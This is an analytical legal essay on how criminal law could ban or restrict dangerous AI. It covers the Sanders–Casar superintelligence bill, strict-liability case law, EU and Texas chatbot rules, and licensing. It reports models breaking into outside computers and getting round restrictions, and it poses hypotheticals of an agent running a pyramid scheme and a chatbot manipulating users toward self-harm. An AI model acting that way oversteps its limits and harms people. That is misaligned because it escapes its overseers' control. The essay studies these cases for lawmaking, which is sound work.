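Sanders and Casar had narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence by the time they introduced their bill to ban it. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release for the introduced bill, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, "match or exceed" has become "exceeds"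 and "a broad range" has become "most". A model that was only as good as a competent professional at law, medicine and programming might have met the old definition, but wouldn't meet the new one.

It is still unclear which humans a system must outperform, and how a court would count domains. Suppose a system is better than everyone at mathematics but worse than most people at running a shop. Whether it outperforms humans in "most domains" could depend on whether algebra and geometry count as one domain or two.

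The disempowerment test avoids the counting, but nobody can safely run it. A UK private member's bill on superintelligence has the same problem. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill relies on a system's ability to neutralise or subvert the authorities. Prosecutors would have to infer that ability from lesser ones. That may be one reason why the American bill also bans "precursors", and why *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's page about the UK proposal, includes a promise to monitor and restrict them.

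#### Precursors and penalties

The American bill also covers traits that fall short of superintelligence but "could lead to" it. It calls them precursor characteristics and names six, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, and deploying includes use inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Casar has also said that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons, and its official summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, according to Stan.

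The American bill borrows the idea of a "precursor" from chemistry, where the word has a firmer meaning. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a precursor is a chemical that takes part in making a toxic one. The idea is workable there because any competent chemist can confirm, for example, that thiodiglycol can become mustard gas. The bill lacks that certainty, since whether automated research "could lead to" superintelligence is a forecast that experts disagree about. Even for chemicals, the treaty allows peaceful uses, so factories may still put thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink.

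Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

People who break the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

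#### The sponsors' reasons

In a statement released by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The office based its case largely on the summer's incidents, in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside computers. According to MeriTalk, it also noted that the big AI companies had said they would pause development if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

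Some people inside the industry agree with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The engineer, speaking for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The best argument for banning such precursors is that if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a law that applies only once it exists is useless. There may be nobody left able to enforce it. A legislator who accepts that premise has to forbid something that comes earlier, and will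 inevitably forbid some systems that would never have led to anything worse.

#### Would the bill outlaw present models?

Reason argues that it would, citing a press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. The magazine also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In September, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) had reported disclosures from leading laboratories that AI was increasingly building its own next version.

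Reason is right about hacking, because the incidents that Sanders's office used to justify the bill are also evidence that existing models have the trait. Its argument about research is less clear. Reason says that even if people dispute whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, the word "automate" has no such qualifier. But the system must be able to automate "the process" of research and development, which could mean the whole process or any part of it, and a model that writes code for human researchers has automated only a part. American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge might well choose the narrower reading, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would be unwise to count on that.

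The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Casar said openly that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities other than superintelligence, and the pause would stop work on the most advanced systems anyway. But a pause is much milder than a ban on possession, because a company could comply with it by stopping new work, while a ban on possessing any system that can hack might force the company to delete models its customers were using the day before.

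Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, objected on different grounds in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even for years, and supported a federal AI agency. But he opposed a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI, which he thought would leave the United States behind. He also called the proposal naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, and said it focused too much on hypothetical risks and too little on present ones. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, similarly objected that a ban would give up medical advances, scientific research and lower costs for families.

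Marcus wrote on 3 September, before the bill's text was available. His point about benchmarks still holds after the later changes, since a court would have to decide what "most domains" means. His point about hypothetical risks is weaker against the introduced bill, because hacking has already caused real incidents. The precursor list makes the bill address present risks more directly, but this also makes it too broad.

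#### Narrower wording

Marcus preferred a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. It would let developers keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align and control them. Unlike a permanent ban, this gives developers a way to earn permission. The proposal would be a good basis for licensing but a poor definition of a criminal offence, because nobody could tell from the wording alone whether a particular model exceeded the limit.

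The sponsors could keep more of their approach in a criminal ban if they removed "could lead to" from the definition and relied on a closed list. The new department could add to the list after giving public notice, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention amend its schedules. The research trait could become "able to develop a more capable AI system from start to finish without human direction". That wording would allow a model that helps engineers work faster but ban one that could do the whole job without them.

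The bill could also require several traits together. An earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, is closer to this. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the systems of most concern to the Act's evaluation programme as ones that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. Requiring all three traits would cover far fewer systems than requiring any one of them.

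Narrowing the ban delays the point at which the law applies. If AI is already speeding up AI research, there may not be much time between a system that helps to build its successor and one that can build it alone. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress, and its drafters will have to decide how much of that time to give up. They could use two definitions. Developers would have to report a system with any of the present six traits and let inspectors examine it, but they would face prison only under the narrower definition. A developer who misjudged the broad definition would then have to deal with paperwork, not criminal charges.

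### Possessing, making, supplying and using

The same definition can be reasonable or oppressive depending on what it stops people doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons. A ban this broad is appropriate for something with no legitimate use, but harder to justify for an AI model that can defend a network as well as attack one.

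Of the possible bans, a ban on possession can be enforced earliest and against the widest range of people. It covers people who stole a model, downloaded one or forgot they had one. It also covers businesses that store files for others, such as cloud companies and sites that host thousands of models uploaded by strangers. These businesses can't test everything they hold, so what the holder knew is especially important under this kind of ban.

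A ban on making models with a forbidden capability targets developers, who have the best chance of preventing the problem. But developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. If making the model were enough to complete the offence, honest testing would produce evidence for the prosecution, and a cautious lawyer might advise against testing. A drafter can avoid this by forbidding developers to continue training, keep or release a model once they have reason to think it has the capability.

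For downloadable weights, supply is the most dangerous step because it cannot be undone. A regulator can order a company to shut down a service, but cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. A ban on supply alone would leave developers free to study dangerous models, which is useful for defence. But it would not have covered the intrusions of 2026, which happened while companies were testing models and did not result from selling or publishing them. This is a good reason for the American bill to include internal deployment among its forbidden acts.

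"Fund" is the most questionable verb in the bill. A venture capital firm that pays for a laboratory's computers may have real influence over what the laboratory builds, while a pension fund with a small stake has almost none, and neither may know what the latest model can do. The word could also cover a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next training run. A drafter who wants to reach investors should at least limit "fund" to money given for building the forbidden system.

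The narrowest restriction covers only the criminal use of a model. Laws against hacking, fraud and extortion already apply to people who deliberately use AI to commit those crimes. Banning only this use does not restrict researchers and security firms, but the ban applies only once someone has attacked or tried to.

A rule that describes the forbidden thing more broadly should forbid fewer acts. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, written to stop manufacturers from evading drug laws with new chemicals, covers almost anything that affects a person's mental state when consumed, apart from exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and food. But it mainly punishes making and supplying these substances, and simple possession is an offence only in prisons and similar places. The UK offence on child abuse image generators bans mere possession, but of a narrowly defined object. The American bill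 defines its object broadly and also forbids nearly every act involving it, which is why the objections to its definition are so serious.

### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

A different approach is to describe what the AI system does in terms taken from existing criminal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, will carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The risk counts as catastrophic if this would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

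The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a similar approach. That version referred to conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

Comparing an AI system with a human is appealing because legislators don't have to write a new list of bad behaviour for machines, and people already have some idea of what theft is. It also seems to let legislators avoid asking whether the system has a mind.

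Most of these crimes are defined partly by a state of mind. In California, murder generally requires malice, and theft requires an intent to deprive the owner of their property. A person who takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel, believing it is theirs, has not stolen it. When an AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, whether the same act would be theft by a human depends on whether that human made a mistake or meant to keep the money. New York's 2025 wording made this problem unavoidable because it covered only crimes with a fault element.

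The same problem arises with Claude Mythos 5 and its harmful software package. The imagined human could be someone who knew the targets were real or who thought it was all a simulation. To choose between these versions, a court would have to decide what the model believed, which is the question the comparison was supposed to avoid.

One solution is to presume the necessary state of mind and look only at the outward conduct. Every mistaken payment would then count as theft. This would be intolerable in an offence punishable by prison, but it matters much less in California's law, where the phrase helps to define the risks that developers must plan for, and breaches lead to civil penalties. The thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars also exclude suitcases and small payments. The same presumption would be reasonable in a duty to report incidents, where including an innocent mistake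 would only lead to an unnecessary report.

The other solution is to name the conduct directly. California does this for cyberattacks, which it lists separately from the crimes that depend on a comparison with human conduct. A drafter could go further by describing a system that "enters a computer without the permission of whoever controls it". An investigator can check that against access logs and the owner's evidence, without asking whether the system thought it had permission. This approach works well for break-ins and killings but badly for fraud and extortion, where the outward act is often just a message, which is criminal because the sender knows it is false or means it as a threat.

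A rule against models that can break into computer networks is best written as a description of what the model can do, with a stated level of difficulty. A list would miss new models, the web-hosting firm could not work out the training compute from its forgotten file, and a test of design purpose would miss general models that had learned to hack. The rule should forbid making, possessing and supplying such a model, and should define a break-in as entering a network without permission, not as conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The firm's file would then be forbidden if it could do what the rule describes, whoever made it and for whatever reason, although the firm might still have a defence.

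## Choosing how much fault the rule requires

Once a drafter has described the forbidden model, someone has to decide whether people must know what it is to be guilty of holding it. Legislatures often make it an offence to possess or sell something without saying what the accused must have known, so a court has to work out years later how much knowledge the offence requires. American and English judges have been doing this for a century, mostly in cases about drugs and weapons. Their decisions are a fair guide to how a court would read a short, badly drafted AI offence.

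### Drugs, bomb casings, grenades and rifles

The US Narcotic Act of 1914 banned the sale of opium or coca products without an official order form. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged the defendants with selling both without the form. The indictment did not allege that they knew what the drugs were, so the trial court threw it out. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Taft's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. Sellers had to find out what they were selling, and risked punishment if they were wrong. Taft thought Congress had probably also taken into account that sellers can check their goods and that prosecutors struggle to prove what a seller knew.

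Thirty years later, *Morissette v. United States* limited that reasoning. Morissette, a scrap collector, went deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and came back with three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators he thought the government had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that belief and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine for knowingly converting government property. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because theft had always required a guilty mind, and Congress could not have removed that requirement just by failing to mention it.

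Balint's offence was one of a newer group that lawyers call public welfare offences, which arose with factories, fast traffic and the mass distribution of food and drugs. According to the opinion on FindLaw, courts had been willing to drop the fault requirement for these offences because the accused could usually prevent a violation by taking reasonable care, the penalties were small, and a conviction did little damage to the offender's reputation. Justice Jackson also warned that the obvious effect of dropping the requirement is "to ease the prosecution's path to conviction".

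*United States v. Freed* (1971) concerned a federal law that forbade anyone to possess a "firearm", defined to include hand grenades, that was not registered to them. The Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendants knew their grenades were unregistered, since hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not an innocent act. Justice Brennan explained in a separate opinion that the defendants had to know that they possessed the items and that the items were grenades, but not that the grenades were unregistered. An AI offence could likewise require defendants to know that they possessed a file and what it could do, but not that they lacked a licence.

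The most important of these cases for AI is *Staples v. United States* (1994, Justia). Police found an AR-15 in Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but somebody had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from the military version, which made it a machine gun under the same law that covered the grenades. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict if he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. They convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Thomas's majority opinion required proof that Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun.

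The majority accepted that guns are dangerous but noted that they are also common. About half of American homes had one, so owning a gun does not put people on notice in the way that owning a grenade does. On the government's reading, someone who inherited a rifle and left it in the attic could have gone to prison because its parts had worn down enough to make it fire automatically. The ten-year maximum sentence made the majority even less willing to believe that Congress had meant this. The majority also explained that even under *Balint*, sellers had to know they were selling drugs of some kind. So American courts usually require the accused to have known they were dealing with something dangerous, even for offences they call strict.

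The two dissenters would have let each jury decide whether the weapon was dangerous enough to alert its owner to regulation. The majority thought judges had to define which kinds of weapons met that test. The majority's approach seems right for AI too, because jurors would disagree widely about whether a file of model weights is dangerous enough to meet it.

The Court called its decision narrow, and lower courts soon disagreed about how far it went. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1432* lists several appeal courts that applied it to silencers and short-barrelled guns, and two others that refused to extend it to certain weapons.

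### Must a developer know what its model can do?

If an American statute did not mention knowledge, a court following *Staples* would probably still require proof that someone with a general-purpose model knew it had the forbidden capability. Downloading a coding assistant is ordinary and lawful, and the file gives no outward sign that the model can break into a network. A model can also gain a forbidden capability when somebody connects it to better tools, much as a rifle can become automatic through wear. A model sold on a criminal forum as an attack tool is closer to a grenade. Someone who knows this about the model has had fair warning, and a court might not require proof that they knew they needed a licence.

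But a developer is more like Taft's drug seller, who is in the business and can check the goods, than like the person with a rifle in the attic. Large developers test their models for hacking ability and keep the results, so prosecutors can prove what they knew. The *Staples* majority was confident that knowledge would be easy to prove, partly because firing an automatic weapon makes it obvious that the weapon is automatic. Running a model reveals much less about what it can do. A small company could use an assistant for a year without finding out that it can break into a bank's computers, because nobody has asked it to.

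A knowledge requirement also favours developers that don't test. A developer that suspected the truth and cancelled the test may still count as knowing it, but one that never thought about it does not. A legislature can deal with the second kind of developer by requiring tests and fining companies that skip them, without sending anyone to prison.

In *Staples*, the Court was interpreting a statute that did not say whether knowledge was required, and it noted that Congress could explicitly remove the requirement. The Court had already rejected, in *Balint*, the argument that punishing people who are ignorant of the facts denies them due process. Federal courts will therefore usually enforce a rule that applies "whether or not the person knew what the model could do." Some state courts are less willing to do so. In 2021, Washington's supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law,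 which did not require proof of knowledge.

### A farmhouse and a building site

The leading English case is *Sweet v Parsley*, decided by the House of Lords in 1969. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher in Oxford, rented a farmhouse and sublet most of the rooms. She kept one for herself and visited occasionally to collect her letters and the rent. In June 1967 police found cannabis resin and LSD hidden in the garden, and cannabis in cigarette ends in the kitchen. Magistrates fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking cannabis, even though the prosecution accepted that she had known nothing about it.

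The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid explained that courts presume Parliament does not intend to make criminals of people who are not at all blameworthy. If the definition of an offence does not mention the accused's state of mind, judges must read in a requirement of a guilty mind unless they find good reason to think Parliament meant otherwise. Lord Diplock put the principle more narrowly, saying the accused should go free if they honestly believed, on reasonable grounds, in facts that would have made the act innocent, which would not protect a landlord whose belief was foolish.

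Sweet's lawyers pointed out that the prosecution's reading would also have covered hostel wardens, hotel managers and prison governors. A cloud company that rents computers to thousands of strangers is in much the same position, because it can set rules and remove customers but doesn't normally know what they are running.

The Privy Council's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1984) shows when courts set the presumption aside. Somebody on a Hong Kong building site removed part of a temporary support structure, although the approved safety plans required that part. Prosecutors charged the contractor with departing from the plans "in any material way". They also charged the contractor, its project manager and its site agent over work likely to cause injury. The judges held that, to be convicted on the first charge, the contractor had to know about the departure, but not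 that it was material. On the second, all three defendants had to know how the work was being done, but not that it was dangerous.

Lord Scarman said in *Gammon* that the presumption is particularly strong where an offence is "truly criminal", and that a statute can displace it only on a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Strict liability must also help achieve the statute's purpose. The judges thought it would here, because builders who could not plead ignorance of the danger would be more vigilant.

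*Gammon* is a better model for AI than *Balint*. Under *Gammon*'s approach, a developer that knowingly switched off a monitoring tool before a risky test would be liable even if it thought the tool was unimportant. It would have had a warning, because it knew it was departing from its approved plan. The approach only works if there is such a plan, so it suits licensed developers much better than people who have downloaded a file.

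### The case for strict criminal liability

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues for strict offences by describing crimes for which nobody would otherwise be liable. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to make a lot of money and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme using workers it hired through freelance websites. The user didn't intend this, and the developer didn't foresee it. The workers are guilty only if they knew what they were taking part in.

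The paper considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds that only one of the 20, a user who asked for a crime, is clearly liable. That figure exaggerates the problem, since five of the 20 are AI agents, which the law cannot convict, and a crime does not need four guilty parties. But the pyramid scheme scenario does show a real gap in liability if the workers knew nothing.

The paper limits its remedy for developers to "systemic risks", meaning large and possibly irreversible harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructure. For users, it proposes strict liability for dangers that are common knowledge. It compares a user who releases an agent with the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable under England's Animals Act 1971 without proof of fault. The comparison is a good one, but the Act makes keepers pay compensation without making them criminals, so it supports civil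 claims better than new offences.

Strict liability would make cases easier to prove. Logs can show that an agent entered a network, whereas finding out what several hundred engineers knew about it could take years. Strict liability may also deter carelessness better than a fault-based rule. Developers would have a reason to look for new precautions, since following normal industry practice would not protect them from liability. Ignorance would not protect them either, so they would be more likely to test their models, provided the law gave them a safe way to report or delete a dangerous one.

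The case for a strict offence depends on the developer having some control over the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concedes that developers may already be trying to reach the level of safety that such an offence would demand. If no known method reliably stops users from getting past a model's safeguards, a developer can avoid the offence only by not releasing the model. If a legislature wants that outcome for a few very dangerous systems, it should ban their release explicitly.

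### The case against it

The oldest objection is that people should not be punished for something that wasn't their fault. A small fine for selling watered-down milk may be tolerable, but a conviction for possessing a cyberweapon could end someone's career even if the sentence is light. A drugs conviction is a serious matter for a schoolteacher, which gave Sweet more reason to appeal than the £25 fine did.

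Over-caution is a more practical worry, and not only among security researchers. A website that hosts models might delete every security tool, including those that help hospitals find weaknesses in their own networks. Criminals would be less affected, since they are already breaking the law.

Strict offences also give prosecutors a great deal of discretion. In *Sweet v Parsley*, the prosecution argued for a net with a "fine mesh", because a court could always discharge an innocent person who got caught in it. That leaves officials to decide afterwards who the real offenders are. Sweet's case gives reason to doubt that they would decide fairly, because the prosecution dwelt on her tenants' long hair and neglect of washing and argued that nobody should be surprised if "beatniks" took drugs. If thousands of people held copies of a forbidden model, police could similarly choose to pursue the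 people they disliked.

### Companies and machines

The objection about blame is weaker when the defendant is a large company. A company cannot go to prison, it can insure against some losses or pass them on to customers, and it chose to enter a dangerous business for profit. But its shareholders and staff bear part of the punishment, and a fine on a one-person hosting firm is in practice a fine on its owner. If the penalty is to dissolve the company, hundreds of blameless employees may lose their jobs, so proof of fault matters more.

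Companies are no less prone to over-caution than individuals. Large firms may be more easily deterred than an enthusiast working at home, because their lawyers look for reasons to say no. Being a company has a mixed effect on selective enforcement. A big developer can afford to fight an unfair prosecution, but regulators have a motive to pursue small firms that can't.

Punishing the machine itself would be simpler in one respect. On the usual view that present AI systems cannot suffer or be wronged, convicting one without fault is no injustice. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider this option for cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, but no human is culpable enough to convict. They answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind by noting that courts already attribute employees' mental states to corporations,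 and that strict offences require no guilty mind. Punishment might also satisfy victims and give owners a reason to take care, since they would lose a valuable system.

Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decide against punishing AI. Doing so would probably mean giving it some form of legal personality, with drawbacks that are hard to predict, and they think more modest changes would achieve most of the benefits. These include creating new offences for people who are careless with AI and naming a responsible person for each system.

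*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also rejects the idea of punishing an AI system, for more practical reasons. If a court punishes one running copy of a model, the user can open a new chat window and start again. If it punishes the whole model, it also punishes all the copies that did nothing wrong. Deterrence therefore fails unless the threat is really directed at the owner, in which case the court might as well fine the owner. Shutting down or retraining a dangerous model may well be necessary, but this is a safety measure that requires no proof of fault, like recalling a car with bad brakes.

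### The same chatbot in Europe and Texas

Two laws treat intent in opposite ways. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

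Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot in both places. The company trained the model to keep people talking, and the model has learned to frighten lonely users when they try to leave. The chatbot encourages one of these users to hurt himself, and he does.

| What happened at the company | EU AI Act | Texas law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended or noticed the behaviour | Probably a breach, because the effect is enough | No breach |
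| Staff read complaints about it and changed nothing | Probably a breach, with a stronger case for a large fine | Probably no breach, because allowing something is not the same as aiming at it |
| A manager had the model rewarded for encouraging self-harm, because it kept users online | A breach | A breach, because the manager chose self-harm as a means |
| The manager did the same, but the model never influenced anyone | Uncertain, since the ban also refers to causing a person to take a decision | Probably a breach, because the law covers the aim |

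The word "purposefully" makes the first row less certain, because it could mean that the European test requires intent after all. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission takes the broader view that the ban can cover manipulation a system has learned without its provider intending it. Without that reading, the words "or the effect" would add little.

In the second row, the company knows that its product is hurting people and keeps selling it, yet the intent requirement in Texas probably protects it. Adding "or knowingly" to the Texas rule would cover this company without exposing one that didn't know about the harm. The European test, on the other hand, leaves an honest developer unsure how much influence counts as distortion. Companies will probably respond by making their products blander, which may or may not be a loss.

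The European law requires less fault than the Texas law but carries much heavier fines. European authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Texas maximum for a violation that cannot be put right is $200,000, plus daily penalties if it continues. The heavier European fines are easier to defend because authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount, so fault still affects how much a company pays, though not whether it broke the law.

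### Two layers in export control

A legislature can require different levels of fault for different penalties. American export control law, which restricts sales abroad of advanced AI chips among many other things, does this. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. The maximum for each violation is the greater of $374,474 (the figure set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, meaning one that the accused knew was unlawful. It can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

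If a clerk at a chip distributor fails to notice that a customer is on a restricted list, the distributor may have to pay a civil penalty, but the clerk has not committed a crime. A manager who knows the sale is illegal and relabels the boxes to hide it may go to prison.

Civil penalties can badly hurt a company without anyone proving that it meant to break the law. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, after disagreeing with the department about what the rules covered. Penalties without proof of intent are much easier to justify for a multinational with a compliance department than for a student who emailed a file abroad.

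### Matching fault to the penalty

The cases and the export rules support a working rule that the law should require more fault for heavier penalties. The Model Penal Code applies it to killing, where the harm is the same but the penalty depends on fault. Someone who kills purposely or knowingly can go to prison for life, someone who kills recklessly normally faces up to ten years, and someone who kills negligently up to five.

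Legislatures don't always follow the rule, and courts have let them depart from it. Sellers convicted under the law in *Balint* faced up to five years in prison, and the builders in *Gammon* up to three. The UK's offence of possessing a child abuse image generator also carries five years, although the prosecution need not prove knowledge. In each case, the accused was handling or doing something that ought to have made them careful. The working rule therefore needs a second part: the more ordinary the thing looks, the more the prosecution should have to prove. For example, a grenade-like object can justify a stricter offence than a coding assistant can.

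The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It is not a strict liability bill, and juries don't find recklessness lightly. Indiana prosecutors, for example, charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. They alleged that executives had known of the danger and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company, according to Mondaq.

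A fault requirement gives little protection when a ban is so broad that everyone in the industry knows they might build something it covers. A leading AI developer may be aware of that risk every time it trains a model. If its last model could hack, it knows the next one probably will too. Under a ban on any system able to hack, the jury would only have to decide whether the risk was justified, which amounts to asking 12 people whether advanced AI is worth building. Some juries would convict and others would acquit on the same evidence.

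Another weakness is that the bill sets the same maximum sentence for reckless and intentional violations. A judge could give a reckless developer a shorter sentence, but the threat of 20 years would still affect plea negotiations and deter people from some research. The bill would fit the working rule better if it kept the longest sentences for people who knew they were building or keeping a forbidden system, set a much lower maximum for recklessness, and left carelessness to civil fines. Canadian courts add another safeguard for regulatory offences by acquitting defendants who prove they took all reasonable care.

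Under the rule against models that can break into networks, a prison sentence should require proof that the holder knew they had the model and either knew it could break into networks or consciously ignored a serious risk that it could. A regulator should be able to order the model deleted without proving fault, and to fine a business that cannot show it took reasonable care. The small web-hosting firm would lose the forgotten file and might have to pay a fine, but nobody there would go to prison.

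## Writing the exceptions, licences and defences

A security consultant hired to attack a hospital's network and an extortionist planning to lock its patient files may have the same model on their laptops. A rule that required proof of intent would cover only the extortionist. Without that requirement, the drafter must protect the consultant another way. A regulator can approve the consultant beforehand, or a court can decide afterwards whether the consultant had a good reason for holding the model or took enough care. A safe harbour combines the two approaches, with the legislature listing steps in advance and a court later protecting anyone who took them.

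### Licences and exemptions

An applicant for a licence has to satisfy a regulator before getting the dangerous thing. If a case later reaches court, there is little to decide beyond whether the holder had a licence. American law regulates the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, whatever they wanted it for. Fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and several other groups may not have select agents at all, and face up to ten years in prison if they do.

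A licence shows that the holder was suitable when it applied, but some of its staff may be unsuitable. At a 1999 U.S. House hearing, Representative Bart Stupak said that the people who had committed crimes with biological agents were laboratory workers trying to infect personal enemies. A Justice Department witness described a hospital technician in Texas who spread *Shigella* bacteria over doughnuts and made 19 people ill. A licensed security firm could similarly employ someone who sells access to its hacking model. The licence should therefore limit which employees can use the model and require the firm to log what they do with it.

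Established companies can also abuse licensing by lobbying for conditions that only they can afford. Stupak worried that the burden might lead laboratories to drop useful research. If every licensed model had to be kept in a guarded data centre, the big developers could comply, but many of the small firms that find faults in their products could not.

Somebody also has to inspect the licence holders, and a separate licensing office would be safer than the UK AI Security Institute. Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, and they might be less open with it if it could take away their licences. Representative Henry Waxman didn't want the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, to do a similar job because it depended on researchers' cooperation.

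An exemption covers a named body without imposing further conditions. Sabin (2004), a Justice Department official, told senators in September 2004 that unregistered possession of the smallpox virus carried at most five years in prison. That December, Congress raised the penalty to at least 25 years and exempted only conduct by, or under the authority of, the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A defendant need only point to that authority. Such a narrow exemption suits smallpox because only two official repositories in the world hold the virus. A list of exempt bodies for computer network testing would leave out most of the thousands of firms that do it.

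Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask for an exemption too, although they have strong reasons to use a hacking model for real attacks. Their contractors might then claim that all their work was for the government. A legislature can reduce this risk by exempting only particular projects and requiring records that an outside inspector can read.

### A test of justification

A justification test lets people hold something without prior approval if their reasons stand up to scrutiny. The best model is section 175(b) of the American biological weapons law. The U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) originally covered possession of a biological agent only "for use as a weapon". Congress added section 175(b) because that offence depended too heavily on proving what people planned to do.

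Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, described two cases to Congress as head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section. Larry Wayne Harris had ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier and kept them in the glove compartment of his car. He said he was a microbiologist writing a training manual for the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. Having the vials was legal, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud for misusing a laboratory's registration number in the order. Thomas Leahy had apparently made ricin, a poison found in castor beans, in his basement. Prosecutors struggled to show that he meant to use it. He pleaded guilty only after they added a charge over a different poison, which he had mixed with a solvent and put in a spray bottle.

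At the 1999 hearing, the Justice Department proposed a remedy modelled on a chemical weapons law that Congress had passed the previous October. Congress adopted it in October 2001, weeks after someone began mailing anthrax to journalists and politicians. Section 175(b) makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent "of a type or in a quantity" that, in the circumstances, isn't reasonably justified by a preventive, protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years.

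In a case like Harris's, prosecutors would now have to prove that the defendant knew he had plague bacteria and that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify keeping them as he did. They would not have to prove that he planned to infect anyone. "Bona fide" means genuine, so he could not defend himself just by calling it research, and the jury could ask what the experiment was, where his laboratory was and why he needed live plague.

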